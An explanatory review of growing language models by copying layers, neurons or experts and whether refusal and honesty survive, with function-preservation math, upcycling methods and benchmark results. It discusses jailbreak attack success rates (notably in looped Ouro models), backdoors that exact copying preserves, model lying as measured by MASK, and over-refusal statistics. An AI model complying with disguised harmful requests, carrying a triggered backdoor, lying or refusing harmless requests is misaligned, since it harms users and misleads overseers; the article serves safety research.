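# Do safety properties survive when AI models are grown by copying their parts?

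## How is a language model grown by copying its parts?

Model growth means making a larger neural network from a trained smaller one. Developers usually grow a language model by duplicating some of its layers, neurons or subnetworks, assembling the copies into a bigger model, and training that model further. The idea is about ten years old, and developers now use it on models with hundreds of billions of parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training adjusts).

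Developers also train language models to behave in particular ways, such as refusing to help with a crime or answering truthfully. A stable tendency of this kind is called a trained disposition. It depends on the same weights as the model's other behavior, and growth copies those weights while later training changes them. Few studies have compared a model's safety before and after growth, so much of the analysis has to start from how growth works.

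### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds something to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write layer ℓ as two additions, leaving out some rescaling steps:

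h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn is the attention part, which moves information between positions. In "the cat sat down because it was tired", attention can bring information about "cat" to the position of "it". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to length *d*. The entries of the longer list are the neurons. At the end of the stack, the residual stream equals the original token vector plus everything the attention parts and MLPs have added.

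This additive design makes copying easy. Every layer takes in and outputs a vector of length *d*, so a copy of any layer fits anywhere in the stack unchanged. But it may not work properly there. If a developer puts a copy of layer 12 directly after layer 12, the copy receives a stream that already includes the original's contribution, and adds a second one.

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, some layers have several MLPs, called experts, instead of one. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token and selects the top K. The layer then adds up the outputs of those K experts, weighted by their scores. Adding experts therefore increases the number of parameters, while the computation per token depends on K. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a current example from the developer InfiX AI, a model with 209 billion parameters that uses about 14 billion of them for each token.

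### Wider layers, more layers, more experts

A developer can widen a model by lengthening the vector in the residual stream or by adding neurons inside the MLPs. In *SPARKLING*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried both on a small MoE model halfway through its training. Some runs doubled the vector's length from 1,024 to 2,048, and others doubled each expert's inner width from 512 to 1,024. When the new neurons are copies, each has the same incoming weights as its parent, so it produces the same value. The next matrix then receives every value twice, and halving its weights restores the original sum.

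Layer duplication makes a model deeper by inserting copies of its existing layers. If a model has layers 1, 2, 3, stacking puts a copy of the whole sequence on top, giving 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. Interposition puts each copy next to its original, giving 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model grown from 3 to 6 billion parameters. In a well-trained model, the average size of the weights rises from layer to layer through most of the model. Stacking interrupts that pattern because the small weights of the first layer now follow the large weights of the last. The drop was about ten times the usual difference between neighbouring layers. Interposition kept the pattern, and it gave lower loss (prediction error) and better benchmark results than stacking once the small model had trained past roughly the optimal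 amount for its size.

InfiX AI saw no clear gain from interposition and chose stacking, partly because interposition would have broken the regular alternation of two kinds of attention layer in its model. So the better arrangement seems to vary with the model. The result from Wang and colleagues is probably more relevant to trained dispositions, since safety training comes late and a model that has had it is normally well past their threshold. However, they measured loss and general ability, and a smooth profile of weights does not guarantee that refusals stay intact.

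Growth by experts has two starting points. One is a dense model, which applies all its parameters to every token. *Sparse Upcycling* (Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2022) turned half of a dense model's MLPs into MoE layers, usually with 32 experts each, and made every expert a copy of the MLP it replaced. It left the attention parts and the remaining layers unchanged. The routers began with random weights because a dense model has no router to copy.

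Expert upcycling starts from a model that already has experts and a trained router. In *Expert Upcycling*, Dwivedi, Huang and colleagues (2026) copied the experts and gave each copy its parent's router weights, plus a tiny random offset so that the router would not treat parent and copy exactly alike. They left K unchanged, so the larger model does no more computation per token than the smaller one. Wang and colleagues instead doubled K along with the number of experts and added slight noise to the copies' weights. InfiX AI copied only the experts that received the most tokens.

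### Why developers grow models

The main reason to grow a model is to save computing time. In the experiments of Dwivedi and colleagues, a training step took about 2.2 seconds with 32 experts and 4.2 seconds with 64, so each step on the smaller model saved time. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters, doubled its experts to reach 13 billion, and continued training. The whole run took 27,888 GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip), about 32% less than the 41,328 needed to train the 13-billion-parameter model from the beginning. The grown model matched the other on loss, but its average score on eleven benchmarks was slightly lower, at 52.1 against 53.4. Those benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions, but not refusal or honesty.

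Growth also lets developers reuse earlier work. Wang and colleagues point out that laboratories train many small models and discard most of them, when they could use them to grow larger ones. Developers can also grow models that someone else has trained and released. Many public models come in a version that has already had safety training, and a developer who grows that version inherits its dispositions along with its knowledge.

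### Growth before and after safety training

Training a language model has two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text and gains most of its knowledge and skill. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes those that score well more likely. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches dispositions such as refusing harmful requests.

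Developers can grow a model before or after safety training. InfiX AI grew InfiX-V1 before it, enlarging the model four times during pretraining on 13.36 trillion tokens. It first activated more experts per token, then stacked layers, then copied experts, and finally activated more experts again. Post-training came afterward, so growth could not damage the model's refusals, because it did not have any yet. It is still an open question whether a grown network takes up safety training as well as one that had its full size from the start.

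Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open-weight models and found that refusal and compliance habits stayed similar within a model family across generations and sizes. They infer that post-training shapes safety behaviour more than architecture does. If so, the usual post-training should also work on a grown model, which is mildly reassuring. But the evidence is indirect, because they did not compare grown models with ungrown ones. They also had only a few generations per family, and the differences between families were not statistically significant.

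Growth after safety training is the harder case. The developer starts with a model that already refuses harmful requests and answers honestly to some degree, copies its parts, and then continues training it on general text or something narrower, such as code. The model's safe dispositions have to survive both the copying and the further training. A developer can repeat the safety training at the end, but that requires suitable data and a good training method, and someone who has grown another laboratory's public model may have neither.

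### Measuring refusal, over-refusal and honesty

Researchers test whether a disposition has survived by sending the model a fixed set of prompts and classifying its replies. Al Hasan and Biswas use other language models to sort replies into refusals, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. To test refusal, researchers usually send a collection of harmful requests, such as the benchmark HarmBench, and measure the share that the model answers harmfully.

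A model that refused everything would pass that test, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. The XSTest benchmark pairs safe and unsafe prompts of similar structure to detect over-refusal.

Over-refusal and harmful compliance were almost uncorrelated (−0.03) across the 21 models in the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas. On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts and answered 0.30% of toxic ones unsafely. For DeepSeek-R1-7B, the figures were 0.26% and 29.71%. Airavata, a model for Indian languages, did badly on both, with 40.70% and 11.70%. A grown model that refuses more often than its parent is therefore not necessarily safer, so a test of growth needs both measures.

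A jailbreak is a prompt that hides or reframes a harmful request, for example as a role-play, to get past a model's refusals. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, plain or disguised, that a model answers harmfully. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) measures plain requests separately, using a baseline unsafe-response rate, which is the number of unsafe replies to unmodified prompts divided by the number of replies evaluated. Measuring them separately is useful for studying growth because a grown model might still refuse plain requests but comply more often with disguised ones.

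Attack success rates from different studies are hard to compare. Maple and colleagues note that some researchers count an attack as successful when the model does not explicitly refuse, others when it makes a real attempt to respond, and others only when the reply fulfils the harmful purpose. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) adds that some supposedly harmful test prompts are not harmful, and that an automated judge may make more mistakes on one system's replies than on another's. A grown model's attack success rate therefore means little unless the same researchers have tested its parent with the same prompts, attacks and judge. Even then, the judge's error rate may differ between the two models if growth has changed the style of the replies.

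Honesty is harder to measure. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a truthful answer as one that matches the facts and an honest answer as one that matches the speaker's own beliefs, so a model with a mistaken belief can be honest and wrong. To test honesty, researchers therefore need some estimate of what the model believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ask the model a factual question several times in neutral terms and take a consistent answer as its belief. Separately, they give it a task in which a falsehood would be convenient, such as writing a press statement for someone whom the facts embarrass. If the statement contradicts the belief, they count it as a lie. Their honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so a model that merely became more evasive would also score better.

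Ren and colleagues score accuracy separately from honesty, by comparing the model's belief with the truth. Among 27 models from 2025 and earlier, those trained with more compute were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). This matters for growth because a grown model is meant to be more capable, and it could well do better on a test of factual truth simply because it knows more, while its honesty stayed the same or declined. Scores on MASK also differ widely between models released around the same time. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, gives about 45% for that model and most of the models it was compared with, and 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

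### When a disposition could be lost

A model could lose its refusals or its honesty either when its parts are copied or during later training. To tell which, one has to test the grown model before that training, as well as the parent and the finished model.

The copying comes first. It takes a single step and uses no data, but it can change what the model computes. Function-preserving expansion methods avoid this by producing a larger model whose output is identical to the smaller one's for every input, so every disposition survives that step. Other methods do change the output. When InfiX AI stacked layers, the loss jumped and then fell below its old level within 100 training steps. But loss is an average over ordinary text, so its quick recovery would not show that refusals had recovered too.

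Continued training can also undo a disposition later, even if the copy was perfect. The copies receive different updates and become different from each other, which is called symmetry breaking, and the uncopied parts of the model change too. If the training text contains no harmful requests or temptations to lie, nothing in it corrects a model that is becoming less likely to refuse or to answer honestly.

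## Does a grown model behave the same before any further training?

Whether a grown model behaves the same before further training depends on how the developer makes the copies. With function-preserving methods, a few lines of algebra prove that the behavior is identical. With other methods, the behavior is only close on average. The difference probably matters more for refusals than for general ability, because harmful requests are a very small part of the text developers use to measure that average.

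### Copying neurons and adding layers exactly

Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, gave the definition that later work uses. If the small network computes f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ stands for the weights, then growth preserves the function when the larger network g, with weights θ′, satisfies

f(x; θ) = g(x; θ′) for every x.

The equation holds even for inputs nobody has tested, which makes it useful for safety. Chen and colleagues worked with image classifiers, but their method for widening a layer also applies to the MLPs in a transformer.

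Suppose a neuron has the value 3 for some input, and its outgoing weight to a neuron in the next layer is 2.0. It contributes 3 × 2.0 = 6 to that neuron. A copy with the same incoming weights also has the value 3. If both kept the outgoing weight of 2.0, they would contribute 12 together. With a weight of 1.0 each, they contribute 3 + 3 = 6, as before.

This works for any input because the two copies always have equal values. If that value is v and the outgoing weights are a and b, their combined contribution is va + vb = v(a + b), which equals the original whenever a + b = 2.0. Weights of 1.5 and 0.5 would also work. Chen and colleagues split the weight equally, so if a neuron ends up with c copies, each copy gets the original outgoing weights divided by c.

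A model can be made deeper by inserting a layer that passes its input through unchanged. Whether this works depends on the layer's nonlinear function. The common choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone, so applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. A logistic sigmoid would squash the values a second time and change the output.

Transformers offer an easier route, because their layers only add to the residual stream. The attention part and the MLP both end in a matrix that writes their result into the stream, the output projection. If the developer sets both output projections to zero, along with any constant terms, the new layer computes

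h′ = h + 0

h(new) = h′ + 0 = h.

The layer's weights other than its output projections can have any values, so they can be copied from an existing layer. A plain copy that keeps its output projections intact does add something to the model's computation, and experiments are needed to determine how that affects behavior.

When a network is widened by copying neurons, the identical neurons tend to receive identical updates in training. Chen and colleagues therefore advise adding a little noise to the copies, unless the training method already treats them differently at random. Because of this noise, the original method for exact growth often produces a network that computes only approximately the same function when training starts.

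### Normalization breaks many of the older methods

The layer equations in the previous section left out some rescaling steps that matter here. In *Masked Structural Growth for 2x Faster Language Model Pre-training*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved that most earlier ways of growing transformers are not exact, either because of these steps or because of how the methods add layers.

The rescaling step they examined, layer normalization, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation. It then applies trained weights, which a developer can copy. For example, a residual stream with entries (1, 2, 6) has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 2.16, so the third entry becomes (6 − 3)/2.16 = 1.39. Copying the second and first entries widens the stream to (1, 2, 6, 2, 1). The mean falls to 2.4 and the standard deviation to about 1.85,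 so the third entry becomes 1.94. Splitting the outgoing weights cannot correct this, because the normalized values of the original entries have changed.

A developer can avoid the problem by copying every entry equally often, since the vector (1, 2, 6, 1, 2, 6) has the same mean and standard deviation as (1, 2, 6). But then the width must at least double each time. Yao and colleagues give the example of a target width of 768, which a developer would have to reach from 384 even if a model of width 512 trained better. Copying the neurons inside an MLP remains exact even if some are copied more often than others, because the usual design has no normalization between the MLP's two matrices.

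They point out that adding depth by stacking or inserting copied layers does not preserve the model's function. One earlier method set the normalization weights in each new layer to zero. This preserves the function exactly in models like GPT, which normalize only what a layer reads from the residual stream. In models like BERT, an older design that normalizes the stream itself, it turns the whole output into zeros.

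Their own solution is a mask, a number that multiplies everything the new parts produce. It starts at 0, and the normalization step ignores the new entries, so the grown model matches its parent exactly at any width. The mask then rises to 1 during training, over 5,000 steps in the main experiments, and an exact match is guaranteed only while it is at 0.

Exact growth also improved ability slightly. In one comparison on BERT-large, Yao and colleagues tested growth with and without masks, initializing the new weights the same way in both cases. The masked version averaged 83.2 on the language benchmark GLUE, and the unmasked version averaged 82.2. On a schedule that packed several expansions into a short period, the scores were 79.1 and 77.9. Developers therefore have some reason to prefer exact growth apart from safety, although they could easily give up a difference of about one point for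 some other benefit.

Gesmundo and Maile (2023), in *Composable Function-Preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures*, showed how to expand a transformer without masks while keeping its outputs exactly the same. They proved this for six kinds of expansion: increasing the number of neurons in the MLP, the number of attention heads (parallel units within the attention part), two sizes inside each head, the width of the residual stream and the number of layers. They mainly used the same method that allows a new layer to be added without changing the output, which is to set to zero the weights through which a new part would affect the old ones.

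Two of the six need a correction as well. Many large language models use a simpler form of normalization, RMSNorm, which divides each entry by the root mean square of the vector. For (3, 4), the root mean square is about 3.54, so the first entry becomes 0.85. If the developer widens the vector to (3, 4, 0, 0), the root mean square drops to 2.5 and the first entry becomes 1.2. Multiplying the trained scaling weights by √2/√4, or about 0.71, brings it back to 0.85. The attention scores need a similar factor because the model divides them by the square root of the number of entries in a vector, and that number has grown.

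A developer can combine the six expansions or apply them one after another, with training in between. This allows exact growth of a dense transformer in all the usual dimensions. Some of the new weights must be zero, and the rest can take any value, so this is growth by copying only if the developer fills the rest with copies of existing weights.

### Making experts from a dense model

One might expect sparse upcycling to be exact automatically, since the experts are identical and it does not matter which one processes a token. But the MoE layer weights their outputs before adding them up. If the selected experts have weights p₁ to p_K, and each computes the same function MLP(x), the layer's output is

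p₁ MLP(x) + … + p_K MLP(x) = (p₁ + … + p_K) MLP(x).

This equals the original only if the selected weights sum to 1. Routers convert scores into weights with the softmax function, which makes the weights positive and sum to 1. He, Khattar and colleagues (2024), in *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts*, compared applying softmax before and after selecting experts. If the router first selects the top K experts and then applies softmax to their scores, the selected weights sum to 1 and the new model matches the old one. If it applies softmax to all the experts' scores first, some of the weight goes to experts that aren't selected, so the selected weights sum to less than 1.

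With 8 equally weighted experts and K = 2, each expert has a weight of 1/8, so the selected pair's weights sum to 1/4 and the MLP's contribution to the residual stream shrinks to a quarter of its former size. The rest of the stream is unaffected, so the model does not collapse, but every later layer receives a vector that did not occur in training. Because a new router has random parameters, the pairs' weights do not all sum to exactly a quarter, and the amount of shrinkage varies somewhat from token to token.

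Dividing the selected weights by their sum fixes this. In an example from Komatsuzaki and colleagues, weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 are divided by 0.6 to give 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17. However, in much of their work the experts choose which tokens to process, so some tokens get no expert and lose the MLP's contribution. Komatsuzaki and colleagues describe the new model as exactly equivalent to the dense one only for tokens that at least one expert selects.

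Preserving the original model's behavior is harder when developers cut the MLP into slices to make many small experts. Suppose an MLP is cut into two halves, each half has two copies, and K = 2. The router has to choose one copy of each half. If it chooses both copies of the first half, the output counts that half twice and leaves out the second. He et al. found that a naive version started with a very high loss and never got back to the original level. They fixed the selection problem by giving all the slices in each complete set the same router weights, which guarantees that the top K includes one copy of every slice.

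The output's scale also needs correcting. With 64 experts, each an eighth of the original size, and K = 8, the output is 8 times too small if the router selects experts before applying softmax, and 64 times too small if it selects them afterward. He and colleagues compensate by enlarging the experts' weights. In their 15-billion-parameter model, the nonlinear function squares its input, so multiplying both matrices by s multiplies the output by s³, and they set s to the cube root of the missing factor. For 8 full-sized experts with K = 2, the missing factor is 4 and s is about 1.59. *Marco-MoE*, a 2026 report on multilingual models, uses a similar cube-root correction for sliced experts and describes fewer sudden jumps in the loss as a result, with about the same final loss.

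These corrections assume roughly equal router weights, so they restore the right scale on average but not for each token. A developer who cares only about the finished model's ability doesn't need the grown model to match the dense model exactly at the start. Applying softmax first consistently gave He and colleagues better models, even though that order breaks the match. Komatsuzaki and colleagues found that making the weights sum to 1 helped their image models but not their language models, whose average score on the SuperGLUE benchmark was 78.8% with the adjustment and 79.3% without it.

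### Copied experts compete for places

In expert upcycling the experts already differ, so it matters which ones the router selects. Dwivedi and colleagues give each copy its parent's router weights plus a tiny random offset, and leave K unchanged.

In a model with K = 2, if expert A scores 2.0 for a token, expert B scores 1.0 and the others score less, the router selects A and B. If it then applies softmax to those two scores, the layer's output is 0.73 A(x) + 0.27 B(x). After every expert is duplicated, the two copies of A score about 2.0 and the two copies of B about 1.0. The router still selects only two experts, which are now both copies of A. The output becomes 0.5 A(x) + 0.5 A(x) = A(x), and B no longer contributes to it.

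The tiny random offsets do not prevent this. They determine which copy of A ranks first, but they could return B to the selection only if its original score was almost as high as A's. Dwivedi and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the selection may change when copies compete for places. With K = 8 and every expert doubled, copies of the four highest-scoring experts would fill all eight places, and the next four experts would drop out.

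In their largest experiment the effect was probably less widespread, because they made more copies of the experts to which the loss was most sensitive and left some experts uncopied. If A has no copy, the router still selects both A and B. Doubling K would also solve the problem. The router would then select both copies of A and both copies of B, and with softmax weights each pair would add up to its parent's old share. Wang and colleagues did double K, but the noise in their copied experts still prevented an exact match. Doubling K also requires more computation for each token, which Dwivedi and colleagues wanted to avoid.

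They state that exact preservation is "structurally unavailable" for MoE models, since even a tiny change in the router can alter which experts it selects. This seems too strong, because their own proof uses an exact expansion. In it, the new experts have zero weights and scores of minus infinity, so the router never selects them. The expanded model behaves just like its parent, but the new experts receive no training signal and would never learn. Exact preservation is unavailable in general when the copies are active and K is unchanged.

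For the approximate version, Dwivedi and colleagues report that the gap in loss between the parent and the grown model is below 0.01 in practice. But in the experiment that grew a model from 7 to 13 billion parameters, training loss rose by 0.06, from 1.32 for the parent to 1.38 immediately after the expansion. They do not explain the discrepancy. Both gaps are small compared with the loss of 10.5 for a model of the larger size with random weights. Within 22 billion tokens of continued training, the grown model had overtaken a version of the parent that kept its original size.

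A rise of 0.06 in loss means the model's probability for the correct next token falls by about 6% on average (a geometric average, since loss is the negative logarithm of that probability). If the fall were the same for every token, few replies would change much.

### What an exact copy keeps

Function-preserving growth leaves attack success rate, over-refusal and honesty scores unchanged, apart from randomness in sampling replies and small rounding differences in the hardware. If the developer has carried out the method correctly, they don't need a test to establish this.

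The guarantee also covers the parent's faults. A jailbreak that works on the small model works on the large one, and the large model keeps any backdoor, which is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the parent writes harmless code unless its input contains a certain phrase, in which case it inserts a security flaw, the grown model does the same, because the equation holds for every input, including those with the phrase. Growing another developer's public model therefore gives no further assurance that it is safe.

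The guarantee also covers only outputs. Some safety tools work on a model's internal vectors, for example by reading the residual stream after a certain layer to detect a harmful request. Adding layers changes the layer numbering, and widening the stream changes the vector's length, so a developer would have to adapt such a tool even though the model's replies are identical.

Developers do not normally release a grown model before further training, since they grow models in order to train them. In practice, exact growth is useful for tracing failures. If the copying provably did not change the model's behavior, but the finished model complies with more harmful requests than its parent, the cause must be a later step, such as added noise, a rising mask or the training itself.

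### A small average change can hide a large one

When growth is only approximate, developers usually judge it by the change in average loss, which can hide large increases on a small share of tokens. If the average rises by 0.06, the loss could have risen by 0.06 on every token, or by 6 on 1% of tokens and not at all on the rest. On that 1%, the probability of the correct token would be about 400 times lower. If the loss also fell by 0.06 on each of the other 99%, the average would barely change.

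The tokens that a refusal depends on probably make up much less than 1% of ordinary training text. If they were one token in 10,000, a rise of 6 on each would add only 0.0006 to the average. That would be well below the 0.01 gap that Dwivedi and colleagues describe as negligible, and it would be negligible for their purpose of growing a model in the middle of pretraining.

Average loss also doesn't measure how close a model is to complying with a request it refuses. Loss measures how well the model predicts existing text, while a refusal is text the model generates, and it can depend on the first few words of the reply. If "I can't" is only slightly more probable than "Sure" at the start, a small shift may reverse the order, and the rest of the reply then follows from that beginning. A model that refuses by a wide margin could tolerate a much larger shift.

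None of this shows that approximate growth weakens refusals. Copies of expert A push out expert B because of the router's scores, not because the request is harmful. The change is small for a token on which B had a weight of 0.05, but it could be large for one on which A and B had nearly equal weights and did different things. The risk therefore depends on whether the experts that help produce refusals usually rank first or second in the router's scores, and on whether other layers can make up for a missing expert. If those experts usually rank first, doubling them could strengthen their influence, which might lead to more over-refusal.

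Growth can go wrong in other ways that the loss does not reveal. *Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) describes growing a dense model with 1.78 billion parameters into an MoE model with about 119 billion, in stages, on a single machine with eight GPUs. In several of the failures, the loss looked plausible even though the expansion had already broken something the rest of the training depended on. Shravan judges these silent failures the most expensive kind. The report does not cover refusals, but it measures loss separately for each domain, such as code and Indian languages, so a problem in one domain is less likely to be hidden in the total.

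A developer can apply the same idea to safety by comparing the newly grown model's reply to each harmful request with its parent's. With an exact method, any difference larger than rounding error indicates a programming mistake. With an approximate method, this comparison is the only direct evidence of whether the model's safety behavior has been preserved, and it requires a fair number of prompts. If the grown model refuses all of 300 randomly chosen requests that its parent refuses, it could still answer up to about 1% of such requests.

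## What happens to behaviour when layers are repeated without training?

A plain copy of a block of layers changes the model's output at once. Suppose F(h) is everything the block adds to the residual stream h. The original model passes h + F(h) on to the next layer. If the developer repeats the block, the model passes on

h + F(h) + F(h + F(h)).

The last term is what the copy adds. Ordinary training does not make it zero, so later layers receive vectors unlike those they received in training.

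### How a repeated block could affect refusals

In a simplified example, a number s measures how strongly the residual stream leans toward refusal, and the model refuses whenever s ends above 3. One possible block adds 2 to s whatever the request. A harmful request enters the block with s = 2 and leaves with 4, so the model refuses it. A harmless question that sounds alarming enters with 0.5 and leaves with 2.5, so the model answers it. If the block is repeated, the two requests leave with 6 and 4.5, and the model refuses both. Repeating a block that adds a fixed amount should therefore lead to fewer successful attacks and more over-refusal.

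A block could instead move s toward a target t that is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones, by adding a(t − s), where a is the fraction of the distance to the target that the block covers. With a = 0.9 and t = 4, the block raises s for the harmful request from 2 to 3.8, and the copy raises it only to 3.98. With t = 0, the block lowers s for the harmless question from 0.5 to 0.05, and the copy lowers it to 0.005. The copy moves neither value across the threshold, so repetition changes little. It can change the model's behaviour if the block overshoots the target. With a = 1.8, the block raises s for the harmful request from 2 to 5.6, but the copy lowers it to 2.72, which is below the threshold, so the model complies.

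Real blocks probably do some of each. Normalization also rescales the residual stream before later layers read it, so doubling a block's contribution may have less than twice the effect. Whether repetition makes a model refuse more, less or about as often as before therefore can't be determined from the algebra.

### What repetition does to general ability

Most experiments on repeating layers without training have looked for gains in ability. *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs* (dnhkng, 2026) describes how the developer Ng repeated a block of seven middle layers in Qwen2-72B, an open model with 72 billion parameters. Ng reports that the modified model improved on every benchmark of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and took first place. Repeating a single layer did nothing, and repeating too many made the model worse. Ng infers that the middle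 layers form circuits, groups of layers that carry out an operation together and work only when copied whole.

In a follow-up, *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, Ng repeated every possible block of consecutive layers once in Qwen3.5-27B, a newer model with 64 layers. Ng scored each version on 16 mathematics questions and 16 scenarios from EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding. The unmodified model scored about 0.88 on mathematics and 0.74 on emotional understanding. Repeating layers 24 to 34, the best block, raised these scores by 0.1203 and 0.0900.

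Ng then tested 397 promising arrangements on larger sets of 120 mathematics questions and 139 scenarios. Repeating layer 33 alone raised the emotional-understanding score by 0.0945 and the mathematics score by 0.0179. Repeating all eight layers from 26 to 33 raised them only slightly more, by 0.1009 and 0.0279.

The result for layer 33 is hard to reconcile with Ng's other findings. In Qwen2-72B, repeating single layers had no effect. In Qwen3.5-27B, Ng had already tried repeating each layer by itself on the small sets, and the largest gain in emotional understanding was 0.0131. Layer 33 gained about seven times as much on the larger set. Sixteen scenarios may be too few for a reliable score. Ng also picked the winning arrangements by their scores on the larger sets, and choosing the best of 397 results tends to exaggerate the gain.

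In *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025) studied much smaller models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. They duplicated attention layers one at a time and scored the models on ten reasoning tasks from the BIG-bench benchmark. Adding one copy of a layer from the first tenth of the stack raised scores by 8.8% on average. Duplicating middle layers gave mixed results, and duplicating later ones tended to lower scores. These percentages are relative gains, which can look large when the starting score is low. For example, on a task of finding the word that does not belong, the 160-million-parameter model went from 0.25 to 0.34.

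A third scan covered Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, repeated each block of consecutive layers and measured accuracy on six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Repeating layers 18 to 22 improved accuracy the most, but accuracy collapsed when the repeated block included layers from both sides of layer 6.

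How a model was trained also affects how it responds to repeated layers. In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary models with models grown during pretraining by duplicating middle layers. They then repeated a block of four middle layers in the finished models, without further training. The grown models' accuracy on a word-copying task rose to as much as twice its original level, while the ordinary models rarely improved. The first repetition brought the biggest improvement, two usually gave the best score, and further repetitions often lowered it. So a model that has been grown once may tolerate being grown again better, at least on simple tasks like this one.

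### Which layers tolerate repetition

The studies disagree most about early layers. Eyal and colleagues got their best results by repeating those layers, whereas Ng found the most useful blocks in the middle, as did Westerhoff and colleagues. Model size is unlikely to fully explain the difference, because Eyal and colleagues also saw an average gain of 6.8% when they duplicated the first layer of LLaMA 3.1 8B.

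The length of the copied block may matter more. Ng compared the residual stream for English and Chinese sentences in Qwen3.5-27B. In roughly the first five layers, sentences in the same language had the most similar vectors. From about layer 10 to layer 50, sentences with the same content had the most similar vectors, whatever their language, and in the last ten layers the languages separated again. A block that runs from the early layers into the middle therefore sends processed vectors back to layers that normally receive something close to raw text. Repeating a single early layer causes a smaller mismatch. Ng found that running layer 10 three times raised the mathematics score by 0.0774 on the small set.

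Findings about late layers are more consistent. Eyal and colleagues and Ng both found that repeating late layers usually hurts the model, probably because these layers turn its internal representation into particular words. A short block from the middle is the safest choice to repeat in a large model, although the best block differs from model to model.

Some gains from rearranging layers may have little to do with ability. Westerhoff and colleagues re-examined an earlier system that chooses which layers to skip or repeat for each question. With the original prompts and data, its gains came only from fixing the format of the model's answers. A change in format could also mislead the automated judge in a safety test.

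### Missing tests of refusal and honesty

None of these experiments measured refusal, over-refusal or honesty, and no published study appears to have compared them in an ordinary model before and after plain repetition. Results on other abilities are a poor substitute, because repeating one layer can move two abilities in opposite directions. In Ng's scan, running layer 27 twice raised the emotional-understanding score by 0.0131 and lowered the mathematics score by 0.0405. Even the emotional-understanding score is weak evidence about refusals, because judging how people in a scene feel is a different task from declining a request.

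A direct test would take few resources. Ng has released four versions of Qwen3.5-27B, with one, three, five and eight repeated layers, and researchers could compare them with the original model on the same harmful and harmless prompts. They could also repeat one block several times. Over-refusal should rise with every copy if the block gives a fixed push toward refusal, but level off if the block corrects toward a target.

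### Safety in models that repeat their layers by design

The closest evidence on safety comes from looped language models, which developers train to run the same layers several times. The Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, run their whole stack of layers up to four times and can answer after any pass. Like repeating layers without training, changing the number of passes changes the computation but not the weights.

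Early results suggested that more passes made these models safer. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which introduced Ouro, reports that the models' answers to 330 plainly harmful requests became less harmful as the number of passes grew. After four passes, the versions with extra reasoning training gave harmful answers to 0.9% of the requests at 1.4 billion parameters and 0.3% at 2.6 billion.

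Disguised requests gave a different result. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, tested both sizes of Ouro on four sets of harmful requests, first in plain form and then disguised by three automated jailbreak methods. The attack success rates before any additional safety training were:

| Model and type of request | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes | 4 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
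| Ouro-1.4B, plain | 25.9% | 39.3% | 26.9% | 24.4% |
| Ouro-1.4B, disguised | 29.9% | 48.9% | 61.8% | 61.1% |
| Ouro-2.6B, plain | 41.1% | 21.7% | 29.6% | 28.3% |
| Ouro-2.6B, disguised | 48.1% | 70.2% | 72.9% | 71.5% |

In both models, plain requests succeeded less often after four passes than after one, but the decline wasn't steady. The smaller model was at its worst after two passes and ended only 1.5 points below where it started, while the larger model was at its best after two. Disguised requests succeeded much more often with more passes, about twice as often in the smaller model.

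Part of that rise may reflect the model's greater ability to write coherently. A judge counts an attack as successful only if the reply contains something clearly harmful, and a model that writes poorly after one pass will often fail to produce such a reply even when it doesn't refuse. In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) checked replies for repetitive, broken text before scoring them. Only 59% of Ouro-1.4B's replies to harmful requests met their standard after one pass, compared with 92% after four.

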